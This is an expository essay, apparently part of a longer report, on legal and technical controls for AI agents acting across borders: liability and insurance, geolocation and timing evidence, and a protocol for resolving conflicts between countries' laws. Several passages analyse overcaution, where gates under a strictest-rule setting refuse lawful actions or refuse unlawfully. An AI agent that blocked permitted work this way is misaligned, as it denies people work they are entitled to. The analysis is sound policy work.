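Even full damages can't undo a disclosure, such as a leak that tells a violent former partner where a customer lives. A court can sometimes act before the harm occurs, and Rome II also covers damage that is likely to occur. But someone has to see the danger and bring a claim, and an agent can send a file in less than a second. Damages work much better for a wrongly cancelled booking, because a refund can make up for most of the loss.

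### Insurance and strict liability

One of the two main replies from supporters of liability is to make deployers carry insurance, so that somebody can always pay. Insurers could charge less to a deployer that uses a gate, and refuse to cover one that takes no precautions. Rome II lets a victim claim directly from the insurer if either the law governing the claim or the law governing the policy allows it.

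Motor insurance shows that settling responsibility after the act can work across borders. Under the Green Card system, which dates from the 1950s and includes Ireland and Morocco, a person injured by a foreign car can claim through an office in their own country. That office then recovers the money from the foreign insurer. Insurers know much less about AI agents than about car accidents, on which they have decades of data. A fault in a popular model could also produce thousands of claims on the same day, whereas one car crash rarely causes another. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard clauses for excluding generative AI from general business liability policies.

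The other reply is strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was not careless. The victim no longer has to show what the company did wrong, which helps greatly when nobody can explain why a model acted as it did. The company also has a reason to use agents less in areas where no precaution works well. In a 2024 paper, the American legal scholar Gabriel Weil combined strict liability with compulsory insurance and with punitive damages for accidents that came close to a much larger disaster. Weil still sees liability as a promising way to control agents, but only if the law changes (*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, 2026).

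The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes companies strictly liable for defective software, including AI, that they put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, property damage and loss of private data. Only individuals can claim under it, so it would not help Hugging Face or the shipping company. A privacy violation alone is not grounds for a claim. Manufacturers may also argue that a product left their control against their will. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels quoted by Soares, asks whether it should be enough for an AI company to say it didn't want the incident to happen, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent it.

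Strict liability doesn't make an anonymous deployer easier to find, and compulsory insurance works only if somebody enforces it. Police can ask a foreign driver for proof of insurance at the border. The shipping company's server could likewise refuse any agent without proof of insurance, but that would be a check before the act.

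## Whether the place of an effect can be known before the action

A court can work out afterwards where a file went, but a gate has to allow or block the release beforehand, using whatever is already on record. The rival views disagree here because the combined release rule needs a list of the countries an action will affect, and supporters of settling responsibility afterwards can reply that nobody has that list in time. The strength of this reply depends on the action.

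### From a bank account to a worldwide update

The table starts with the action whose place is easiest to know and ends with the hardest.

| Action | Evidence before release | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the rug workshop's verified account | A bank code that includes the country, and the bank's own check on the account holder | The holder may live elsewhere or pass the money on, and a dollar payment usually goes through an American bank |
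| Send a rug to a street address | The address, and the carrier's record of earlier deliveries | The address may belong to a forwarding company |
| Email an offer to a stranger | The email address, and perhaps the stranger's language | The reader may be anywhere and may forward the offer |
| Publish a post | Only the settings that limit who can open it | Readers can get around the settings |
| Update free software that companies worldwide use | Registered users and download records | Nobody has a list of every copy |

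A payment or parcel has one destination, which the bank or carrier must identify to deliver it. An email address shows much less about where the recipient is. The agent can look up the mail server, but a server in Virginia may hold the mailbox of somebody in Lyon. An ending such as .fr shows only where somebody registered the domain name.

Nobody can list the readers of a public post in advance. The publisher can only choose which countries to block, so a gate would have to check the list of blocked countries instead of the readers.

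The effects of the software update are even harder to locate in advance. Suppose the retailer's agent fixes a fault in free parcel-tracking software that companies all over the world download. The retailer could release the fix to registered users in Ireland first, but anyone can copy it from them. The fix would then affect nearly every country, and checking each one's law is not feasible. Legal tests that require a substantial and foreseeable effect would exclude most of these countries for a routine fix, but far fewer if the update deleted users' data.

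### Declared addresses, accounts and satellites

Much of the location information a gate uses was originally typed in by a person, and a declared address is easy to falsify. Some of the best-documented cases come from US export controls on AI chips, where a false address can be worth millions. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) describes the October 2026 arrest of the owner of a California server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers reached China through Malaysia and Singapore under false paperwork about who would use them.

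Visiting the address may not show where the servers are either. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes another indictment, of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly set out non-working replicas with serial-number stickers in place of servers that had already gone to China.

Few couriers would go to such trouble over 200 addresses, so the retailer is more likely to have an out-of-date address. Account records are better evidence because a bank or supplier has usually checked identity documents, but often only when the customer signed up. A customer who opened an account in Lyon may since have moved to Geneva, outside the European Union. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that customer checks work well as a screen before a sale but not as ongoing monitoring.

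A phone or chip can also report its position from satellite signals. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that attackers can fake GPS positions and suggests that authenticated services, such as one from Europe's Galileo satellites, may give more protection. Even a genuine reading locates only one device at one moment, and the retailer's agent would rarely have access to the recipient's device.

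### Network addresses, from Yahoo! to now

Every device on the internet communicates through a network (IP) address, and commercial databases match these addresses to places. A French court examined how well this works in LICRA v. Yahoo!, the case about Nazi memorabilia on an American auction site. Two French associations, including the anti-racist league LICRA, wanted Yahoo! to block people in France from the auctions. Yahoo! replied that this was technically impossible.

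The County Court of Paris consulted three experts, Ben Laurie, François Wallon and Vinton Cerf, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols, and reproduced their findings in its *Interim Court Order* (2000). The experts estimated that a website could correctly identify some 70% of French users. The French association of internet providers had told them that about 79% of connections used addresses identifiable as French. Its members served 87% of people who connected from home. Multiplying the two figures gives about 69%, close to the experts' estimate.

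Most visitors with ambiguous addresses used multinational providers or company networks. AOL's French customers, for example, appeared to be in Virginia. Others used anonymising services that replaced their address with another. Laurie and Wallon proposed asking these visitors to declare their nationality, which they thought would raise the success rate to nearly 90%. Cerf objected that users could lie and that many would consider the question an invasion of privacy.

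The judge accepted the 90% estimate and gave Yahoo! three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs a day. He noted that Yahoo! already recognised French visitors well enough to show them advertisements in French. He also told it to check where buyers wanted their purchases delivered.

A delivery address is much better evidence of location than a network address, but a buyer gives it only after seeing the item. A gate could therefore use it to stop a shipment to France, but not to stop the item being displayed there, and French law prohibited both display and sale. In January 2001 Yahoo! banned most such items from its auctions worldwide, though it said the ruling was not the reason.

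Geolocation is now much more accurate for ordinary connections. Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Prefix*, compared four databases using 37,302 observations from 175 countries, and each database named the wrong country in fewer than 1% of cases. Precise positions were less reliable, with median errors of 3 to 16 km on fixed networks and 179 to 207 km on mobile ones. The country matters more for most legal purposes, and the wrong country was often a neighbour of the right one, as with Germany and France. Satellite connections also caused errors between distant countries, with two databases placing 167 observations from Fiji in the United States.

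The 1% figure leaves out many of the difficult cases, because Nabi and colleagues removed addresses that appeared in more than one place. These probably belonged to shared gateways or to virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a user's traffic through a computer elsewhere. Two other studies concentrated on difficult addresses:

- *WHEREIS* (2026) looked at blocks of addresses in use outside the world region where their owners had registered them. Three databases recognised between 7% and 92% of these blocks, depending on the database and the region.
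- *Leveraging Traceroute Inconsistencies to Improve IP Geolocation* (2025) used signal timing to correct suspicious locations. About 1,900 of the corrected addresses, or 30%, turned out to be in a different country.

A geolocation database can be accurate and still give a different kind of location from the one needed. *Report from the IAB Workshop on IP Address Geolocation* (Iyengar, Livingood and Pauly, 2026) summarises a meeting held by the Internet Architecture Board, which considers the internet's long-term technical design. Participants estimated that the locations network operators publish for their addresses give the correct country more than 95% of the time. But the "location" of an address could mean the user's position, the point where traffic leaves a network, the site of the equipment, or the legal jurisdiction associated with the network, and these can all differ. According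 to the report, people use geolocation in security and compliance checks although it is hard to validate and cannot be relied on for security.

### How certain a publisher has to be

The law does not always require certainty about where an effect will occur. In *Anne Frank Fonds v Anne Frank Stichting* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a free online edition of Anne Frank's manuscripts. Copyright protects some of them in the Netherlands until 2037, but it has expired in Belgium and several other countries. The publishers blocked visitors with IP addresses in countries where copyright still applied. The copyright holder objected that people in the Netherlands could get around the block with a VPN.

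The court held that such a block can be enough if it is "state of the art", which the Dutch courts must decide. If no block were enough, one country's copyright could keep a work from readers in countries where it is free for everyone. Visitors also had to click a button to declare that they were in a permitted country, but the court held that this was not an effective measure because it depended entirely on their honesty. The Paris experts had relied on the same kind of declaration to raise their estimate from 70% to nearly 90%.

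This makes it more practical to check public posts before release. An agent publishing something lawful in Belgium but not in the Netherlands could confirm that an up-to-date block is in place, without predicting who will read the post. However, the ruling is about copyright in works published free of charge. Chapter V of the GDPR contains no rule that a good guess about the destination is enough when a retailer sends personal data abroad.

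### Timing a machine's replies

A cloud company labels its data centres by region, and a customer usually has to trust the label. One way to test it is to time a signal. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so if a machine replies to a server after a round trip of $\rho$ milliseconds, its distance from that server is at most

$$r = 100\rho \text{ km}.$$

Several servers in known places give several circles, and the machine must be where they overlap.

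In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tested whether timing could locate rented machines. For one machine, 169 measuring points around the world replied. After discarding one with an impossible result, they placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre. Accuracy depends on having a measuring point nearby. For another machine, said to be in Sofia, the smallest circle that timing gave for its possible location had a radius of 3,168 km, so timing alone could not rule out Reykjavik.

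Timing can also show only that something is close. A fast reply must come from nearby because signals cannot travel faster than light, but a slow reply may come from a nearby machine whose operator delayed it.

Hardware attestation adds a signature to the reply. A chip with a secret key inside it signs each answer, which shows which chip replied. The owner can still keep the chip in a forbidden country and relay its replies over fibre through an approved one. The signature remains valid because the relay forwards the message unchanged, and only the extra delay gives it away. But honest replies vary in speed too, and the checker has to tolerate nearly all of them. According to Rajaraman and colleagues, the relay distance that can hide in this tolerance is about

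$$d = 100\,(T - T_{\min}) \text{ km},$$

where $T$ is the longest time the checker accepts and $T_{\min}$ is the fastest honest reply, both in milliseconds. In their simulations of ordinary 5G the difference was 39.28 milliseconds, enough to hide almost 4,000 km. Their own design, which puts a 5G radio in the same package as the chip, reduced it to 2.60 milliseconds, or 260 km. That is still far enough to cross a border in much of Europe.

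The retailer could use timing to test whether its servers are in Virginia. Timing would tell it little about the courier, because staff in Casablanca can open a file stored in Paris.

### Signed evidence can still be wrong

In Das's draft, a release point checks an authorisation against the file about to leave. Das does not treat a region label, a network address or a satellite reading as infallible, and writes that "cryptography does not itself prove physical location".

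A digital signature shows who signed the data and that nobody has altered it, but its calculation doesn't depend on where the signer is or whether the data is true. If the courier's contract gives an address in Casablanca but a subcontractor prints the labels in Dakar, the gate can put a valid signature on an authorisation that wrongly names Casablanca.

Signing the evidence is still useful because it binds an approval for Casablanca to that destination. The evidence must come from another source, such as a delivery record, an inspection or a timed reply.

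### The country a model assumes

When a prompt gives no location, a model may still answer for a particular country. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, June 2026) audited seven models, four developed in the United States and three in China. Its 60 short prompts covered subjects such as taxes, labour protections and unemployment insurance, without naming a country. Each model received every prompt in English and in Mandarin Chinese, under three kinds of standing instruction, which produced 2,520 answers. A bilingual reader recorded which country's rules each answer used.

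With no added instruction, many answers compared several countries or stayed general. When instructed to give a single answer, the models used American rules in 74.5% of their answers to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3% of their answers to Chinese prompts. The language of the prompt affected the choice of rules more than the origin of the model did. In this condition, the Chinese-developed models chose American rules for 81.1% of English prompts.

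When a prompt names no country, whether an answer assumes the wrong one depends on the user, so these percentages are not error rates. If an employee in Dublin had typed the English prompts, the roughly three in four answers based on American rules would all have been wrong for her.

Wang and Suresh did not test agents, and the retailer's agent would have more information than a short prompt provides, such as the addresses in the order file. Still, an agent's situation resembles the single-answer condition in that sending a file commits it to one view of the law, whereas a chatbot can describe the rules of three countries and let the user choose. A deployer should therefore name the countries in the agent's instructions. The gate should take locations from records instead of from the model, and treat a missing location as unknown. Wang and Suresh recommend that models ask for the location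 or state which country an answer covers. Stating the country does little for an agent, since nobody may read the statement before the action takes effect.

### The cost of each response to uncertainty

A gate that does not know the country can deny the action, ask somebody for the location, escalate to a person, or apply the rules of every plausible country. The figures below are invented and purely illustrative. Suppose that in one year couriers fail to say where they will print the labels for 1,000 transfers. In 900 cases the true country makes the transfer lawful, and in 100 it does not. The responses work as follows:

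- **Best guess**, included for comparison, identifies lawful and unlawful transfers correctly nine times in ten.
- **Deny** stops everything.
- **Ask** sends the courier an automatic question. In 45 of the lawful cases nobody replies, so the gate refuses. In 4 of the unlawful cases the courier falsely names a permitted country.
- **Escalate** pays a person €10 to investigate each case, and the person is right 99% of the time.
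- **Assume several countries** releases a transfer only if every plausible country allows it. This misses the true country in 2 unlawful cases, and strict rules from countries that turn out not to be involved block 300 lawful ones.

Each wrongful refusal costs the retailer a €50 order. The last three columns give the total cost for three levels of harm from a wrongful release.

| Response | Wrongful releases | Wrongful refusals | Harm of €100 each | Harm of €10,000 each | Harm of €100,000 each |
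|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 10 | 90 | €5,500 | €104,500 | €1,004,500 |
| Deny | 0 | 900 | €45,000 | €45,000 | €45,000 |
| Ask | 4 | 45 | €2,650 | €42,250 | €402,250 |
| Escalate | 1 | 9 | €10,550 | €20,450 | €110,450 |
| Assume several countries | 2 | 300 | €15,200 | €35,000 | €215,000 |

Asking is best when the harm is small, escalating when it is serious, and denying when it is extreme. Other figures would move the boundaries, but the order is plausible for many actions. The risk of misaddressing a delivery message does not justify a lawyer's time, while sending a list of patients might be worth refusing outright.

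The retailer can also combine responses by asking the courier first and escalating to a person only when the courier does not reply or names a country whose law forbids the transfer. A person then reviews at most 141 cases instead of 1,000. This would recover most of the 45 lost orders but would not catch the 4 false answers. To catch those, the gate would need evidence that does not come from the courier, such as a record of where the parcels were posted.

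Refusals do less harm if they are easy to reverse. Rajaraman and colleagues set their time limit so that it rejects about one honest reply in a thousand. An earlier design erased a chip's key after a failed check, which would eventually have disabled honest chips. Rajaraman and colleagues' design pauses the chip until it passes again, and flags it only after nine failures in 1,000 checks. A gate could likewise hold a file and try again when better evidence arrives.

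An agent can apply several countries' rules without waiting for a reply or a reviewer, which helps when it works at night. This approach becomes less useful as the number of possible countries grows, and it works only if one action can satisfy all of their laws.

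## What an agent should do when two countries' laws conflict

A gate may know exactly which countries' laws apply to an action and still find that those laws disagree. There are three kinds of conflict, and only in the first is it always lawful to refuse:

| What the two laws say | Example | Result of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One forbids an act that the other permits | American law lets the retailer sell its customer list, and EU law forbids it | The retailer breaks neither law |
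| One forbids an act that the other requires | An American court orders the retailer to hand over customer records that EU law does not let it send | The retailer breaks the American order |
| Both require acts, but nobody can do both | Irish and Moroccan courts order the retailer to deliver the same antique rug to different people | The retailer breaks both orders |

Let $P_j$ be the set of options that country $j$'s law allows, and count doing nothing, $n$, as an option. A lawful option exists only if

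$$\bigcap_j P_j \neq \varnothing,$$

and doing nothing is lawful only if $n$ belongs to every $P_j$. It always does in the first kind of conflict. In the second, the law that requires the act excludes $n$, and in the third both laws exclude it. The combined release rule tests only the proposed action, so a gate that follows it can deny an action without checking whether the denial is lawful.

There may also be a lawful option that nobody has proposed. For example, a retailer that is barred from sending full customer records might satisfy both countries by sending the records without names.

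### Three settings for a conflict

Sato's Constitutional AI Protocol, in which a gate checks actions against signed records of national law, lets the deployer choose how to handle conflicts:

- The strictest rule wins. If any declared country forbids the action, the gate denies it without consulting anyone.
- The primary country's rule wins. The gate logs a ban in a secondary country but lets the action go ahead.
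- A person decides, and the gate holds the action until then.

In a version dated 9 June 2026, Sato called the first setting "the safest default" for deployments in several jurisdictions. The 28 June version keeps the setting but omits that remark.

The second setting resembles a European Union rule under which many online services mainly follow the law of the member state where they are established. That rule works because the member states agreed to it, with exceptions. The Union has no such agreement with Japan or Morocco, so naming one country as primary doesn't release a deployer from another's law. The setting would also leave a log showing that the deployer's software had detected the other country's ban and gone ahead.

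### The travel booking

In the protocol's travel example, a Japanese company's agent tries to share a guest's location with a logistics provider outside the European Economic Area. The company has declared Japan as its primary jurisdiction and the EU as a secondary one. The record for Japan permits the sharing if the guest receives appropriate notice, but the EU record forbids it under Article 44 of the GDPR. The example uses the strictest-rule setting, so the gate denies the request and logs a conflict.

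The EU record is probably too strict. Article 44 does not forbid sending data outside the area. It requires the sender to meet the conditions in the articles that follow, and several of them could allow this transfer:

| GDPR article | When it would matter to the travel company |
|---|---|
| 45 | The Commission has found that the provider's country protects data adequately |
| 46 | The company and the provider have signed standard clauses, and local law does not undermine them |
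| 47 | Both belong to a corporate group with approved internal rules |
| 48 | A foreign court or authority has demanded the data, which is not the case here |
| 49 | An exception applies, such as the guest's explicit consent after a warning about the risks |

Article 45 may be enough by itself. The Commission has had an adequacy decision for Japan since 2019, and a Japanese travel company might well use a Japanese logistics provider. A lawyer would still have to check that the decision covers this guest's data, because it applies to data sent from the Union and the company may have collected the guest's location in Japan. The GDPR may not even apply. If the company never offered its services to people in the Union and the guest booked after arriving in Japan, there is probably no conflict.

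The company's lawyer advises in the 9 June version that appropriate safeguards would permit the transfer even without an adequacy decision, but the 28 June version omits this advice. A better record would forbid the transfer only when the company has no valid basis for it on file. The gate could then release a transfer covered by signed clauses, which would remove the supposed conflict with Japanese law.

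A companion draft by Sato describes another doubtful conflict, in which a patient's withdrawal of consent under the GDPR directly contradicts national laws that require disease reporting, and it refers the matter to a person. The same record lists a legal obligation as one of the lawful grounds for processing data. A doctor who must report a disease would normally rely on that ground, so the patient's withdrawal would not prevent the report.

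The strictest-rule setting makes overly strict records more costly. Suppose each country's record wrongly forbids 2% of lawful actions, and the mistakes are independent. A gate that applies ten countries' records will then wrongly block

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

of lawful actions, and with 30 countries the figure is about 45%. Another country's record may catch a mistake that is too lenient, but nothing corrects one that is too strict.

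### When refusing breaks the law

In 1996 the EU adopted a regulation, usually called the Blocking Statute, to counter American sanctions that restrict European companies' trade with other countries. It forbids EU companies from complying with the American laws on its list, whether "actively or by deliberate omission". The original list included the American regulations on trade with Cuba, and the Commission added several laws on Iran in 2018.

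Suppose an American group buys the Dublin retailer, and a hotel in Havana then orders 20 rugs. The American regulations also cover foreign companies that Americans own or control, and would ordinarily forbid the sale. The Blocking Statute forbids the retailer to refuse the order for that reason. A gate set to apply the strictest rule would deny the sale because of the American ban, which would breach the Blocking Statute.

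The retailer may refuse to sell to the hotel because the rugs are sold out or the hotel has not paid. Whether a refusal is lawful depends on the retailer's reason, which the gate records. In Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland (2021), a German telephone company had ended its contracts with an Iranian bank's Hamburg branch without explanation. The EU's Court of Justice held that a company normally needs no reason to end such a contract. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that the company did so to comply with the listed sanctions, it must prove otherwise. A log entry citing the Cuba regulations would be strong evidence against the retailer.

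The retailer could ask the Commission for permission to comply with the American rules, on the ground that not complying would seriously damage its interests. It must still obey the Blocking Statute while the Commission decides. It could also ask the American authorities for a licence to sell the rugs, but under the Commission's 2018 guidance, even that request counts as compliance and needs the Commission's permission. An agent that automatically applied for an American licence could therefore put the retailer in breach of the statute.

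Orders to disclose data can create a similar conflict. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign order to hand over personal data can be recognised or enforced only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. But in Aérospatiale (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a foreign law against disclosure does not remove an American court's power to order a party to produce evidence. The judge should still consider how important and specific the request is, whether the information is available elsewhere, and what interests each country has at stake.

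Suppose a Boston wholesaler sues the retailer in Massachusetts, and the judge orders the retailer to produce the records of 200 French customers within 30 days. If the retailer refuses, the judge could fine it for contempt or treat disputed facts as proved. If it sends everything, it may violate the GDPR.

The retailer may be able to satisfy both laws. Article 48 leaves the other grounds for transfer available, and Article 49 includes an exception for transfers necessary for legal claims. The retailer could ask the judge to accept order numbers instead of names and to restrict who may see the file. It could then rely on the exception for the few names the case needs. A record with the rule "never disclose customer data to a foreign court" would prevent this. It would be too strict in the same way as the travel company's record, but here the mistake could lead to a contempt fine.

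The protocol cannot properly represent a conflict in which one country requires an act that another prohibits. When the gate reports a conflict, it labels each country's position "prohibits", "permits" or "not addressed". It has no label for "requires", so the person reading the report may not realise that refusing is also a breach.

The companion draft comes closest to recording a duty in its example of the American rule that financial institutions must report suspicious payments. Under this record, the software blocks a payment when the evidence of money laundering reaches the highest of three grades, and a report is due within 720 hours. But according to the record's own summary of the law, reporting becomes mandatory at the middle grade. At that grade the software alerts a compliance officer and a lawyer but doesn't block the payment, so the deadline, which is part of the procedure that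 follows a block, would not start.

### One strict rule for everyone

When no law requires the act, applying the strictest rule everywhere has advantages. Engineers can build one system instead of one per country, and the gate's decision depends less on uncertain evidence about location. In 2018, for example, Microsoft extended the main rights that the GDPR gives people over their data to its consumer customers worldwide. The approach also prevents a deployer from choosing the most lenient country. For irreversible disclosures, these are good reasons to accept some unnecessary refusals.

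The strictest rule is a worse choice when it restricts what people in other countries can read or do. Google v. CNIL (2019) concerned the right of people in the EU to have certain links removed from search results for their names. Google removed such links from its European sites, but the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined the company €100,000 for not removing them worldwide.

The Court of Justice held that EU law did not require worldwide removal. It noted that many countries either do not recognise this right or approach it differently, and that the balance between privacy and access to information varies by country. Google had to remove the links from its versions for all member states. If necessary, it also had to prevent, or at least seriously discourage, people in the Union from finding them through other versions. France's highest administrative court annulled the fine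 in 2020.

Under the ruling, national authorities may still order worldwide removal after weighing the rights involved. A week later, in a case about a defamatory Facebook post, the same court held that the EU's e-commerce directive allows national courts to order removal worldwide, within the limits of international law. A gate therefore cannot treat every French order as limited to France, and somebody has to read the order to see where it applies.

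Suppose a French court orders the retailer to stop showing readers in France a customer's review that names a delivery driver. The review is lawful in the United States. Under the strictest-rule setting, the gate would block it everywhere. The retailer could instead block it only for readers in France. If the retailer also declared a country that bans criticism of its government, the strictest-rule setting would block that criticism for readers in Dublin too.

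Dividing an action by country works well for publications, which can be visible in one country and blocked in another, but not for a single disclosure such as the 200 addresses.

A worldwide order does not always create a conflict. In Google v. Equustek (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada ordered Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. Google then persuaded a federal court in California to block enforcement in the United States, and asked the Canadian courts to change the order. A British Columbia judge refused in 2018 because the California decision did not show that removing the results would make Google break American law, so Google could obey both countries' laws by removing them.

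### What a person can add

When the protocol sends a conflict to a person, a third draft by Sato requires the software to hold the agent's session until the person decides or time runs out. Under the main protocol, the person can end the session, defer the decision, redirect the agent to cleaning up, or approve the action, but only with a legal basis. The software may list ways to resolve the conflict but must not recommend one.

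To approve the action, the manager must enter the type of authority (such as a statute or court order), its citation, the country and an expiry date. A digital fingerprint of the document is optional. Sato calls this entry "an operator assertion, not a verified legal finding". It still has some value because a regulator can later see what the manager relied on, and having to cite something may make the manager less likely to approve without thinking.

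Verifying the citation would catch an invented statute but wouldn't resolve a conflict between two real laws. The manager who releases the rugs to Havana can cite the Blocking Statute accurately, and the American authorities can still penalise the company, because complying with one law is not necessarily a defence under the other.

A person can help most by trying to resolve the conflict. The retailer's lawyer can ask the Massachusetts judge to narrow the order, or seek the Commission's permission before the company responds to the hotel. If two courts have ordered the retailer to deliver the same antique rug to different people, the lawyer can tell each court about the other's order and ask for a suspension. The agent can collect the documents and calculate the deadlines. If no lawful option remains, the company's managers should decide which breach to risk, because the company will bear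 the consequences.

The protocol's definition of a conflict includes any action that one declared country forbids and another permits or does not address, which could overwhelm reviewers with cases. Under the third setting, an action under an ordinary European ban could go to a person merely because American law doesn't address it, although refusing would break neither law. A deployer would do better to let the gate refuse in such cases and send people the conflicts in which a law requires action. The report should state the required action and its deadline.

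The default timing also suits quick approvals better than legal research. If the person shows no activity for five minutes, the software sends a reminder, and after the third unanswered reminder it treats their time as used up. A lawyer reading cases elsewhere could lose their turn in about 20 minutes unless they defer or the deployer sets a longer interval. If nobody else decides, the software may suspend or end the session. The retailer could then miss the court's 30-day deadline without anyone choosing to disobey the order.

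Das leaves conflicts between countries' laws to legal, contractual, organisational and political processes. But the design defaults to inaction, because nothing leaves without a valid authorisation. A deployment can also require authorisation from several bodies. If an Irish and an American authority both had to approve the release of the customer records, either could block it. That would amount to applying the strictest rule, and the retailer could be in contempt in Massachusetts while the two authorities disagreed.
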